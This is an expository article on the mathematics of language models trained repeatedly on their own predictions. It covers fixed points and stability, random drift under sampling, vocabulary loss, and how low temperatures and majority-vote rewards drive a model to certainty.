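# When a language model trains repeatedly on its own predictions: fixed points, divergence and cycles

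## What a self-training loop is and how its long-run behaviour is described

A self-training loop is a procedure in which a developer trains a model on its own predictions, has it predict again, and repeats. The model may be a classifier that labels photographs, a forecaster that predicts a number, or a language model that writes text. One round consists of predicting and then training. Many papers call a round a "generation", "cycle" or "iteration", though "generation" can be confusing because it also means producing text.

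One round of self-training rarely changes the model dramatically. Over many rounds, small errors may cancel or accumulate, and the model may stop changing, give the same answer to everything, or alternate between two states. Mathematicians describe these outcomes with iterated maps, which apply a rule repeatedly, using each result as the next input. Writing a self-training loop as an iterated map requires a few facts about how a language model predicts and learns.

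### How a language model predicts and learns

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given context, it computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by giving a token with logit uᵢ the probability exp(uᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

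A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so it always continues the example sentence with "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up in a third of the draws. Temperature adjusts how strongly sampling favours the most probable token. The program divides every logit by a number τ before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95, close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. The samples follow the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of exactly 1, which matters a good deal once the samples become training data.

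Language models are trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a batch of text. If a fraction qᵢ of the training examples in one context continue with token i, and the model assigns that token probability pᵢ, the average loss is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ. This is lowest when pᵢ equals qᵢ for every token, so training to the end reproduces the frequencies in the data. A refit trains the model until it matches the current batch exactly, while a nudge takes a small gradient step towards the batch. If the logits can move independently, a step of size η adds η(qᵢ − pᵢ) to each of them. For example, if the batch is a single example whose next token is "the", and the model assigns "the" a probability of .33, a refit raises that probability to 1, a step of size 1 raises it to .57, and a step of size 0.1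 raises it to .35. In a real network the contexts share weights, so raising "the" in one context also shifts probabilities in others. Simple models of the loop leave out this effect.

In a self-training loop, the model trains on words it produced. Jurafsky and Martin also use "self-training" for ordinary pretraining, where the text existed before the model, because each next word in the corpus serves as the right answer and nobody has to label it.

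### The loop as a map

If θₜ is the model's weights at the start of round t, and the function F combines predicting, selecting, assembling a data set and training, then the loop is θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ). *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) works this out in full for n-gram models, which predict the next token by counting what followed the preceding n − 1 tokens in a corpus. Each round fits a model to the corpus, then uses the model to regenerate some or all of the corpus. If the predictions are sampled at random, F is random too, and the same θₜ can lead to many different values of θₜ₊₁. Riis removes this sampling noise by letting the corpus grow without limit, which gives an exact deterministic map.

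F depends on four choices, the first of which is how predictions are picked. A developer who refits on a very large sample drawn at temperature 1 gets the old model back, because the frequencies in the sample match the model's probabilities. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) considers this more important for recursive self-improvement than a universal theorem of collapse would be, because the current model is already the optimum of exact self-training, so nothing pushes it towards a better one. With a finite sample, the probabilities still change by chance, which is called drift. Greedy or low-temperature picks over-represent the model's most probable answers, so each round of training makes those answers more probable. This systematic change is called sharpening. Both drift and sharpening can end in collapse, where nearly all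 variety is lost and one answer or one repeated text has almost all the probability.

Developers often filter or reward predictions before training on them. In classification the usual filter is a confidence threshold, and *CLS* (2022) points to studies in which wrong labels pass the threshold and do harm, especially when there are many classes. For language models, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort rewards by source (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Internal rewards are based on the model's confidence in its own tokens or on agreement among several of its answers. One example is the majority-vote reward, which rewards the most frequent answer among the model's own samples. External rewards come from sources such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient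 Data Synthesis* (2026) also makes internal versus external its main distinction, and describes loops without a lasting external signal as the failure case, in which the range of outputs narrows and errors reinforce themselves. Real-world outcomes can also depend on the forecast, as when predicting a bank run starts one. This is called performative prediction.

New predictions can replace the old data or be added to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) names three arrangements: replace, where each round trains only on the newest synthetic samples; accumulate, where the samples from all earlier rounds stay in the set; and accumulate-subsample, where the pool grows but each round trains on a limited draw from it. Riis instead uses a parameter α, the fraction of the corpus that each round replaces. *Training models on their own outputs*, a 2021 blog post, shows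 the difference with a toy example in which a linear classifier is repeatedly retrained on points that its predecessor labelled. The classifier's direction took a random walk with a steady step size when each round discarded the old points, but the steps shrank when the points accumulated.

The remaining choice is whether each round refits the model or only adjusts it slightly. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) analyses classifiers on clustered data and finds that when only a few rounds are available, relatively large updates on relatively reliable labels can improve the result. The effect of step size on stability is a separate question, which can be answered with the slope test.

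Some further terms come from game theory, because players who adjust to one another round by round also form a map. A best response is the choice with the highest payoff against what the others currently do. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the average of all past play. In replicator dynamics, an option's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

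### Fixed points and the slope test

Most of the concepts appear even when the state is a single number x, such as a predicted price or the probability of one token, and the map is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). The sequence of states from a given start is an orbit. A fixed point is a value c with f(c) = c, which another round leaves unchanged. The slope of the map at c, written f′(c), determines whether the loop returns to c after a small disturbance, as Strogatz derives in the textbook chapter *One-Dimensional Maps*. If the state starts at c + ε, where ε is small, its displacement from c after one round is f(c + ε) − c, which is approximately f′(c)·ε. After n rounds it is roughly f′(c)ⁿ·ε. The disturbance therefore shrinks if the absolute value of the slope is below 1, which makes the fixed point stable, and grows if it is above 1. If the slope is negative, the disturbance changes sign every round, so the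 orbit alternates between the two sides of c.

The straight-line map f(x) = 10 + b(x − 10) has a fixed point at 10 and slope b everywhere. Starting it at 12 gives the following.

| Slope b | First five states | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 11, 10.5, 10.25, 10.125 | settles from one side |
| −0.5 | 12, 9, 10.5, 9.75, 10.125 | settles while alternating |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | stays wherever it starts |
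| −1 | 12, 8, 12, 8, 12 | alternates for ever at the same distance |
| 1.5 | 12, 13, 14.5, 16.75, 20.125 | runs away in one direction |
| −1.5 | 12, 7, 14.5, 3.25, 20.125 | runs away while alternating |

The runaway rows show divergence, which is unbounded movement away from every fixed point. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so for token distributions the word means a runaway towards noise. The same run can diverge in one quantity and converge in another. If a developer keeps pushing a model towards the same token, the gap between that token's logit and the others grows without bound, while the token's probability approaches 1.

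With b = −1, an orbit that starts at 13 repeats 13, 7, 13, 7, but it is only neutral, because nearby orbits do not approach it. A limit cycle is a repeating sequence that nearby orbits do approach. (For systems that move in rounds, mathematicians more often call this a stable periodic orbit.) A straight line cannot produce one, but the logistic map f(x) = rx(1 − x), a simple model of an animal population, can. At r = 2.8 the map has a fixed point at about 0.64 with slope −0.8, and the population settles there in shrinking swings. At r = 3.3 the slope at the fixed point is −1.3, so the population moves away from it, but the curve bends back and the population ends up alternating between about 0.48 and 0.82. Strogatz tests whether such a cycle is stable by treating two rounds as one, which means multiplying the slopes at the two points. Here the product is −0.29, which is between −1 and 1,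 so the cycle is stable. A slope below −1 therefore shows that a loop leaves its fixed point by alternating around it, but where it goes afterwards depends on the shape of the curve farther out.

The test also applies when each round goes only a fraction η of the way to a full refit. If g(x) is the value a refit from x would reach, the slope at the fixed point c becomes 1 − η(1 − g′(c)). If a refit has slope −1.5, going half way changes the slope to −0.25, and the value settles quickly instead of running away. If a refit has slope +1.5, going half way changes it to 1.25, and no smaller positive fraction brings it below 1. Smaller steps can therefore stop a runaway caused by overshooting, but they only slow one that moves steadily in one direction.

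Fresh real data also affect the slope. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* represents grounding as a mixture of the model's current distribution and a fixed reference distribution. If the reference makes up a tenth of the mixture and the developer refits the model to the mixture without sampling error, the slope is 0.9, and the model's distance to the reference halves about every seven rounds.

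When the slope has size exactly 1, the test is inconclusive. The map f(x) = sin x has slope 1 at zero, yet every orbit still converges to zero, very slowly, because of the small terms that the derivation dropped. A self-training loop that uses plain sampling also has slope 1. Riis shows that the expected share of a word in the next round equals its share in this one, whatever that share is. The slope is therefore 1 everywhere on average, so nothing pulls the share back to its starting value, and chance determines how it changes.

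The slope test is also local, so it only describes orbits that start close enough to the fixed point. The map f(x) = x² has a stable fixed point at 0 and an unstable one at 1, and an orbit that starts above 1 never comes near 0. These examples have one number, but a language model has billions of weights, so the test uses the Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives, instead of the slope. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of that matrix has size below 1. Nobody computes this for the full training round of a large model, which is why so much of the theory concerns small models.

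### Changing weights, recycled text and repeated text

People use the word "loop" for three different things that a language model can do, and they often cite findings about one as evidence about another. In a self-training loop, the model's weights change from round to round, so a model that answers differently after round five will also do so in a new conversation.

Self-training differs from repeatedly feeding text back into a model with frozen weights, as when a program has a model revise a draft, then revise the result, and so on. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) studies this second process as a map from one version of a document to the next. Exact fixed points, where two consecutive versions are identical, are too strict a criterion for natural language, so the paper also counts approximate ones, where consecutive versions differ by a few edits and keep a stable length.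 It reports rapid convergence. The term "fixed point" applies to both processes, but here the state is the document, and the model stays the same throughout.

A language model can also repeat itself within a single output, as in "I have a cat I have a cat I have a cat". The model appends each new token to its context and predicts again, and a phrase can start to repeat. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes training time from generation time and notes that the weights stay fixed during generation. He cautions that only the most recent tokens repeat, while the full state never returns to an earlier one because the context gets longer with every token. In his scheme, self-training is the case in which the model's generated text is used to train it.

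Repetitive text is weak evidence that the training is cycling. Among the fixed points that Riis finds for n-gram loops in the limit of an infinite corpus, the extreme cases each consist of one periodic sequence. For example, a model at such a fixed point may write "a b a b a b" without end. Its text has period two, but the loop is at a fixed point because further rounds of training leave the model unchanged. In a two-round cycle, the models of rounds 6 and 8 would match each other and differ from that of round 7, and each might write varied prose. To tell the cases apart, one has to compare how the saved models of successive rounds respond to the same prompts.

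### History

*Decision making via semi-supervised machine learning techniques* (2016) dates the first uses of self-training in classification to 1965–1970, in work by Scudder, Fralick and Agrawala. It then traces the use of unlabelled data in language processing in the 1990s, through Yarowsky's work and Blum and Mitchell's co-training, where two classifiers have to agree. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a method still close to the original: a classifier labels the examples it is confident about, a new classifier is trained on these and the human-labelled examples, and the process repeats. In 2013, Lee called such labels pseudo-labels because they are not guaranteed to be correct. A 2021 blog post describes running the loop on n-gram models and on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Later papers follow the formulations of the self-consuming loop by Shumailov and colleagues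 in 2023 and Alemohammad and colleagues in 2024. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues used majority votes among a model's own answers as a training reward.

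## Training on sampled tokens: random drift towards certainty

In the simplest self-training loop, the model samples tokens at temperature 1, the developer trains it on all of them with no filter or reward, and the two steps repeat. Nothing in this loop favours one token over another, but if each round refits the model to a finite batch, chance alone eventually gives a single token all the probability.

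### Why the average update is zero

If the batch is a single token sampled from the model, a gradient step raises the logit of a token w in proportion to 1 − p(w) when the sampled token is w, and lowers it in proportion to p(w) otherwise. *LP-SFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, gives this rule as the derivative of the log-probability. The model samples w with probability p(w), so the average change in the logit of w is proportional to p(w)(1 − p(w)) − (1 − p(w))p(w), which is zero.

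In the example "So long and thanks for", the word "the" has a probability of .33. A step of size 0.1 raises its logit by 0.067 in a third of the draws and lowers it by 0.033 in the other two thirds, so the changes cancel on average. By the chain rule, the gradient on each of a network's weights is a sum of the gradients on the logits, each multiplied by a coefficient. In any given context, these coefficients do not depend on which token the model samples, so the average update to the weights is also zero. This is true for a model of any size, however its contexts share weights, but it requires plain samples from the current model. Sampling at another temperature or discarding some of the samples before training breaks the cancellation.

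With unlimited samples, the batch gradient equals its average, which is zero, so every distribution is a fixed point for gradient steps, as it is for refits.

### Drift with two tokens

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can follow some context, and the model gives A probability p. Each round, the model samples M tokens and the developer refits it to them, so A's new probability is its share of the sample. This is the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, which describes how gene frequencies change by chance in a population without selection or mutation. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* compares it to drawing genes from a beanbag. One draws a gene at random, puts a copy into the next generation, returns the original to the bag, and repeats this until the next generation is as large as the current one. *Structural Drift* (2010) applied the model to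 sequential learning, where the state is a coin's bias, which follows a random walk until it reaches all heads or all tails.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) show in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* that the expected new share of A is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/M. Variety can be measured as p(1 − p), which is greatest when the tokens are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. The average of p stays the same but the average of p² grows by the variance, so the expected variety after one round shrinks to p(1 − p) − p(1 − p)/M, which equals p(1 − p)(1 − 1/M). Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the same rule for any number of tokens in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, measuring variety as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

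With p = 0.6 and M = 100, variety starts at 0.24 and loses 1% per round on average, falling to half after about 69 rounds and to about 0.088 after 100. Individual runs don't follow this average smoothly. In some, one token soon fills a whole batch by chance, after which the model can produce nothing else, while in others both tokens are still common after 100 rounds. A bound from Seddik and colleagues implies that at most 65% of runs have reached certainty by then. Their bounds on the average time to certainty are wide, from 96 to 4,753 rounds in this example, but their simulations suggest that the time grows in proportion to M. The usual approximation in population genetics, −2M[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], gives an average of about 135 rounds.

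The expected share also determines how often each token ends up with all the probability. When a run has finished, A's share is either 0 or 1. Its average over all runs is still 0.6, so A's share must be 1 in 60% of them. In the other 40%, the model becomes certain of the token that was initially less likely. Plain sampling therefore does not systematically amplify the initially more likely token. Seddik and colleagues prove that, for larger vocabularies too, each token ends up with all the probability in a fraction of runs equal to its initial probability.

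Drift is slower when only part of the corpus is replaced. Riis finds that the variance of a token's share is proportional to α(2 − α), where α is the fraction replaced. At α = 0.25 this is 0.44, so drift is less than half as fast as with full replacement. For any α above zero, a token that fills k of the M positions still has probability k/M of eventually filling all of them.

Larger batches slow the drift, but a constant batch size never stops it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that the batches have to grow from round to round, and faster than linearly if the training procedure is unbiased. The two-token model shows why. If round t uses a batch of size Mₜ, the expected variety after many rounds is the initial variety times the product of the factors 1 − 1/Mₜ. With batches of 100, 200, 300 and so on, the product still tends to zero, though extremely slowly. With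 batches of 100, 400, 900 and so on, it tends to 0.984, so on average nearly all the variety survives.

### How long rare words last

A rare token can disappear in a single round. A token with probability 0.01 appears once on average in a batch of 100, but the chance that it doesn't appear is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it is missing, the refit sets its probability to zero, and the model never samples it again.

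Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate how long words survive when each round replaces the whole corpus. If a rare word occurs λ times in the original corpus, the probability that the model still uses it after k rounds is close to 1 − exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ). A word with 10 occurrences has about an 82% chance of surviving 10 rounds and an 18% chance of surviving 100. With 100 occurrences, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 86%. Since gₖ lies between 1/k and 3/k, the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count. The proof covers only models that ignore context, but in runs on the Wikitext-2 corpus, with a million generated tokens per round, the number of words surviving in n-gram models with longer contexts also stayed close to the bounds.

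Benati and colleagues derive a formula for the time until the first token disappears, which is much shorter than the time a typical token lasts. In simulations with 100 possible tokens of unequal frequency and batches of a million, the first token disappeared after 45.6 rounds on average, and the formula predicts 46.4.

Suresh and colleagues consider forgetting slow, because a frequent word occurs so often in a large corpus that losing it would take a very large number of rounds, but Seddik and colleagues expect collapse in a given context to be fairly quick. In both analyses, the time grows with the number of samples, so the disagreement is about which samples to count. A word may occur a million times in a corpus, while a particular three-word context in which it could appear occurs only five times. The model can then become certain about what follows that context within a few rounds and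 still use a large vocabulary overall.

Riis's runs on English prose are consistent with this. He fitted trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, to the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, and ran the loop for 12 rounds. The table gives the percentage of the original distinct words and distinct three-word sequences that remained at the end.

| Corpus | Words left, a quarter of the text replaced per round | Words left, all text replaced | Three-word sequences left, all text replaced |
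|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 86.0 | 47.3 | 21.1 |
| Austen | 84.7 | 44.9 | 16.9 |
| Darwin | 82.5 | 40.8 | 16.5 |

More than half the vocabulary disappeared under full replacement, as did a much larger share of the three-word sequences, because a sequence can disappear even when all its words survive. When a context is missing from the corpus, Riis's models drop its oldest word and predict from the shorter context, so the text stays fluent. But many phrases share the shorter context, so the continuation is more generic than the one the model lost.

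### Adding samples to a growing pool

The outcome is different if the developer keeps the old data and adds new samples to it. In the extreme case, the developer adds one sampled token to the pool and refits the model on everything before sampling the next. This is Pólya's urn, in which one draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the pool starts with 6 copies of A and 4 of B, the first draw can move A's share only to 7/11 or 6/11. Once the pool holds 1,000 tokens, one more draw changes A's share by less than a thousandth.

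Pemantle (2007) states the main result in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. A's share converges to a random limit, which has a Beta(a, b) distribution for starting counts a and b. For counts of 6 and 4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.15. Most runs settle between 0.45 and 0.75, and B ends up more common in about a quarter of all runs. No run reaches certainty. For counts of 600 and 400, the standard deviation is only about 0.015, so the share stays close to 0.6.

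The outcome differs from full replacement because variety shrinks by a different factor at each step. If the pool holds n tokens, adding one multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/(n + 1)². Starting from 10 tokens, the product of these factors is 10/11, so the expected variety falls from 0.24 towards 0.218 and no further. Under full replacement, each refit on a fresh batch of 100 tokens multiplies the expected variety by 0.99, so it falls towards zero.

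We can also see why the limit is random by comparing the orders in which balls can be drawn. The probability of drawing A and then B is 6/10 × 4/11, which equals the probability of drawing B and then A, 4/10 × 6/11. In general, the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many As and Bs it contains, not on their order. The draws therefore behave like tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random at the start and never changes. Pemantle calls this symmetry a stroke of luck, because most variants of the urn lack it. In Friedman's urn, for example, each draw adds many balls of the colour drawn and a few of the other colour. Even if those numbers are 1,000 and 1, the shares converge to one half in every run. Steadily adding a few balls of the other colour is therefore enough to replace a range of possible limits with a single one.

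A developer would normally add whole batches. For that case, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, bound the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If the first batch is real and all later ones are synthetic and the same size, the bound is at most about 1.64 times its value for the first batch alone, however many rounds follow. Nothing in the loop corrects the early errors, so they stay in the pool, but later rounds add very little error.

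### The fixed points of n-gram models

In the two-token example, the model ends by repeating one token. A model that uses context can become certain in many more ways. Riis's theorem describes all the fixed points of an n-gram model when the corpus is infinitely large. The smallest case is a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. With only the tokens 0 and 1, the corpus has four kinds of adjacent pair, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with shares a, b, c and d that add up to 1. The distribution is a fixed point exactly when b = c. In one long text, a switch from 0 to 1 cannot happen again until the text has switched back, so the model always generates the two kinds of switch equally often.

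Suppose that the two-token texts 00, 01, 10 and 11 have shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in a collection. A model fitted to the collection and run at length produces them with shares 0.25, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.375, and further rounds leave these shares unchanged. Even the first round does not change the model's predictions, so the probability that a 0 follows a 0 stays at 4/7. The round changes only how often each context occurs, which becomes consistent with those predictions.

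The fixed points of this model form a triangle. Its corners are the texts 0000…, 1111… and 0101…, and the pair shares of every other fixed point are a weighted average of the shares at the corners. For larger models, Riis draws a graph in which each context is a node and each n-gram is an arrow from one context to the next. A distribution is a fixed point if the total share of the arrows entering each node equals the total share leaving it. These distributions form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to one closed route through the graph that visits no context twice. The polytope for a trigram model with two tokens has six corners, the repetitions of 0, 1, 01, 001, 011 and 0011, and the polytope for a bigram model with ten tokens has 1,112,083.

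At the corner 0101…, the model stays the same even though its text alternates. It always predicts 1 after 0 and 0 after 1, so any text it generates contains only the pairs 01 and 10. Refitting the model to counts of these pairs gives the same predictions.

At a corner, each context that still occurs has only one possible continuation, so there is no sampling noise and a finite batch reproduces the table as accurately as an infinite one. Inside the triangle, at least one context has two possible continuations, and the share of each drifts. Those points are fixed only in the limit of infinite data. With finite batches, the model drifts away from them until each context that still occurs has only one possible continuation, and then it stops changing.

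The 2021 blog post *Training models on their own outputs* ran this process with a word-level bigram model of Shakespeare, with markers for the start and end of each text. In every round, the model generated texts until they added up to roughly the size of the data set, and the author trained a new model on them alone. After 10,000 rounds, only single sentences remained. The post quotes "Please you see then?" and "By being miss'd, I will not wish thee apart Cousin of duty,". It illustrates the drift but doesn't establish its speed, because it gives no statistics over many runs.

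Neither sentence repeats a word, as the theory requires. If a word occurred twice, the bigram model would need two different continuations for it, and their probabilities would still drift. According to the post, every route from the start marker to the end marker that repeats no word has some chance of surviving. This agrees with Riis's theorem, because a model that starts again after each end marker follows a loop, and the surviving sentence is one pass through it.

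### What changes with gradient steps

Collapse is certain only if the refit is exact. Cross-entropy is lowest when a token missing from the batch has probability zero, but a softmax gives zero probability only for a logit of minus infinity. After any finite number of training steps, the missing token therefore keeps some small probability and can return. In a network, training on other contexts can also raise that probability.

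Smoothing lets n-gram models avoid zeros by adding a little to every count. With one imaginary A and one imaginary B added to each batch of 100, the average map takes A's share, p, to (100p + 1)/102 instead of leaving it unchanged. Its slope is about 0.98 and its fixed point is one half. A's share still fluctuates from round to round and can come near 0 or 1, but it no longer gets stuck there.

The refit model can still be a good approximation for a network that trains thoroughly in every round. Benati and colleagues retrained a small neural network on its own predictions of a random process with 30 states, using 100,000 samples per round. The time until the first state disappeared averaged 311 rounds and closely followed their formula.

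Small gradient steps approach certainty much more slowly than a refit on one sampled token, which reaches 100% in the first round. Suppose two tokens, A and B, have independent logits, and each round samples one token and takes one step of size 0.1. When the probability of A is p = 0.6, sampling A widens the gap between the logits by 0.08, and sampling B narrows it by 0.12. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average zero, so the gap follows a random walk with no preferred direction. Because the softmax is curved, p itself has a very weak average tendency towards one half. The walk also slows down near certainty, where the model almost always samples the favoured token and each such sample barely changes the gap. Starting from p = 0.6, it takes roughly 6,000 rounds on average for either token to reach 99%.

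The walk never settles, at 99% or anywhere else. By a standard theorem, a random walk whose steps have limited size and average zero given the past either converges or repeatedly swings arbitrarily far in both directions. The gap cannot converge, because at any finite value the next step has a nonzero size that does not shrink with time. So the model becomes almost certain of A, later of B, and later of A again, and the reversals never stop. They become rarer as the gap swings wider, because the model must first sample the unlikely token many times. A developer who checks the model at a late round will therefore most likely find it close to certain, and could easily mistake this for permanent collapse.

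## Training on the favoured token: how a preference becomes a certainty

The average push on every token is zero when a model trains on plain samples of its own predictions, but not when the batch over-represents the model's favourite token. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can follow a prompt, and the model gives A a probability of p = 0.6.

Greedy decoding is the most extreme case, because the batch contains only A. A refit raises p to 1 in one round. A gradient step of size 0.1 widens the gap between the two logits by 0.2(1 − p), which is 0.08 at the start. The steps shrink as p approaches 1, but every step raises p, so the model reaches 99% after about 500 rounds, compared with roughly 6,000 for the random walk with plain samples.

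### Sampling at a temperature other than 1

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Refitting on a very large sample therefore multiplies the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1/T. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives this identity for any pair of outputs, so it also holds for larger vocabularies.

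After n rounds at temperature T, the log-odds are 1/Tⁿ times their original value. If the favoured token starts at p = 0.6, ten rounds at T = 0.8 multiply its log-odds by 9.3 and raise p to about 0.98, while ten rounds at T = 1.25 multiply them by 0.107 and lower p to about 0.51. With more rounds, p approaches 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The slope test gives the same result. This map has slope 1/T at p = 1/2, so an even split is unstable at T = 0.8, where the slope is 1.25, and stable at T = 1.25, where it is 0.8. Stability changes at T = 1, and even a value slightly below 1 makes the even split unstable. At T = 0.99, the log-odds still grow tenfold every 229 rounds.

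Ten rounds of training at T = 0.8 have the same effect as sampling the original model once at a temperature of about 0.11. In the example "So long and thanks for", they raise the probability of "all" from .44 to .94. Ten rounds at T = 1.25 leave all four candidate words with probabilities between .23 and .27. A token with probability zero stays at zero at any temperature, so training at a high temperature spreads probability only among tokens that the model could already produce.

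A model can still degenerate when the developer keeps the old training data and adds the model's samples to it. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without enough outside data, sampling at any temperature other than 1 makes the model degenerate, either to a small set of outputs or to a uniform distribution over a large set.

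The pool slows the process down. When it holds k tokens, the next token moves A's share, on average, by 1/(k + 1) of the difference between the tempered share and the current share. Near an even split, a small lead is therefore proportional to k to the power 1/T − 1. At T = 0.8, the pool must grow 16-fold for the lead to double, and at T = 1.25, it must grow 32-fold for the lead to halve.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested part of this rule on Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter language model, in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They fine-tuned the model on its own solutions to programming problems, sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, and tested each resulting model at several decoding temperatures. If training multiplies the log-odds by 1/T, accuracy should depend only on the product of the training and decoding temperatures. A curve fitted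 to that product explained 75% of the variation in test accuracy. This support is indirect because they ran one round of training and measured accuracy rather than log-odds.

### Refitting on a majority of three

Voting also over-represents the favourite. Suppose that in each round the developer samples many groups of three answers, keeps the majority answer of each group, and refits the model to the winners. A wins a group if all three answers are A, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The new probability of A is the sum:

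p′ = 3p² − 2p³

If A's probability starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972 over five rounds. If it starts at 0.4, it falls by the same amount each round and ends the fifth at 0.028.

The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope of the map is 6p(1 − p), which is 1.5 at 1/2 and zero at both ends, so an even split is unstable and certainty of either answer is stable. Convergence is very fast near the ends, because a small remaining probability ε for the losing answer becomes about 3ε² in the next round. B's probability falls from 2.8% after the fifth round to 0.24% after the sixth. Larger groups amplify the preference more; with nine answers per group, a single round raises p from 0.6 to 0.733.

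### Small steps and the fading push

In practice, developers reward the answers that agree with the vote and take a gradient step. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average step for one prompt with two answers. Let z be the log-odds of A. A sampled A contributes 1 − p to the change in z if it earns the reward, and a sampled B contributes −p. In a group of three, a sampled A earns the reward if at least one of the other two answers is also A, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². For a sampled B, the probability is 1 − p². Weighting each contribution by how often it occurs gives the average push:

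F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A step of size η changes z by ηF(z) on average. This change is zero at an even split (z = 0), positive when A is more likely and negative when B is more likely. At z = 0, the map from one round to the next has slope 1 + η/8. This is greater than 1 for every positive step size, so an even split is always unstable.

The push is largest at p ≈ 0.79, where it is 0.096, and falls to 0.0097 at p = 0.99. The push weakens and the random walk slows down near p = 1 because a sample that was already very likely barely changes the log-odds. With steps of 0.1, the average dynamics take p from 0.6 to 0.9 in about 220 rounds, to 0.99 in about 1,220 and to 0.999 in about 10,300. The refit needed only six rounds to pass 0.99.

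Standard refinements of the update do not change this pattern. Many developers subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ding finds that for groups of three, the average push becomes exactly 2/3 of F with the subtraction alone and √2 times F with both steps. In either case, a unanimous group produces no update, and at p = 0.99 about 97% of groups are unanimous.

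In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse training with any number of possible answers, where the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. Training is then in effect a coordination game among the model's samples. The logit of answer i changes in proportion to pᵢ(pᵢ − S), where pᵢ is the answer's probability and S is the sum of the squared probabilities, which equals the average agreement. In "So long and thanks for", S is about .33 and only "all" has a higher probability, so at first only its logit rises. Hwang and Hwang prove that the initially most probable answer comes to dominate from almost every starting point, provided that any added smoothing towards equal probabilities is weak enough.

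They also note that a higher sampling temperature changes how fast the model collapses under such rewards, but not whether it does. In the refit on vote winners, a higher temperature can prevent collapse. The slope at an even split is 1.5/T, so at a temperature of 2 it is 0.75, and a preference of 0.6 falls to 0.576 in one round. The refit trains the new model to match the flattened samples that win the vote. Reward training uses the samples only to determine which answers gain, and flattening does not change which answer is most likely to win.

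### Convergence to the initial majority answer

He and colleagues prove a theorem about majority-vote rewards for one prompt with any number of answers. They start from a common training objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. Under the best model for this objective, the probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. A full update with the current model as the reference therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, repeated updates raise a probability of 0.6 to 0.803, then 0.917, then 0.968.

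The theorem assumes that the majority answer is the same in every round and that every update raises its probability. Under these assumptions, that probability converges geometrically to 1. The probability of every response that ends in another answer falls to 0, while the responses that end in the majority answer keep their relative probabilities. The model can therefore become certain of an answer and still reach it by varied reasoning.

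He et al. checked this on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per step. At the first step, the majority answers had probabilities of only 6.6% to 15.1%. By step 50, training had raised these to between 98.5% and 99.8%, and the majority answer to each problem had never changed. An answer can therefore become nearly certain even if it starts with less than half of the probability.

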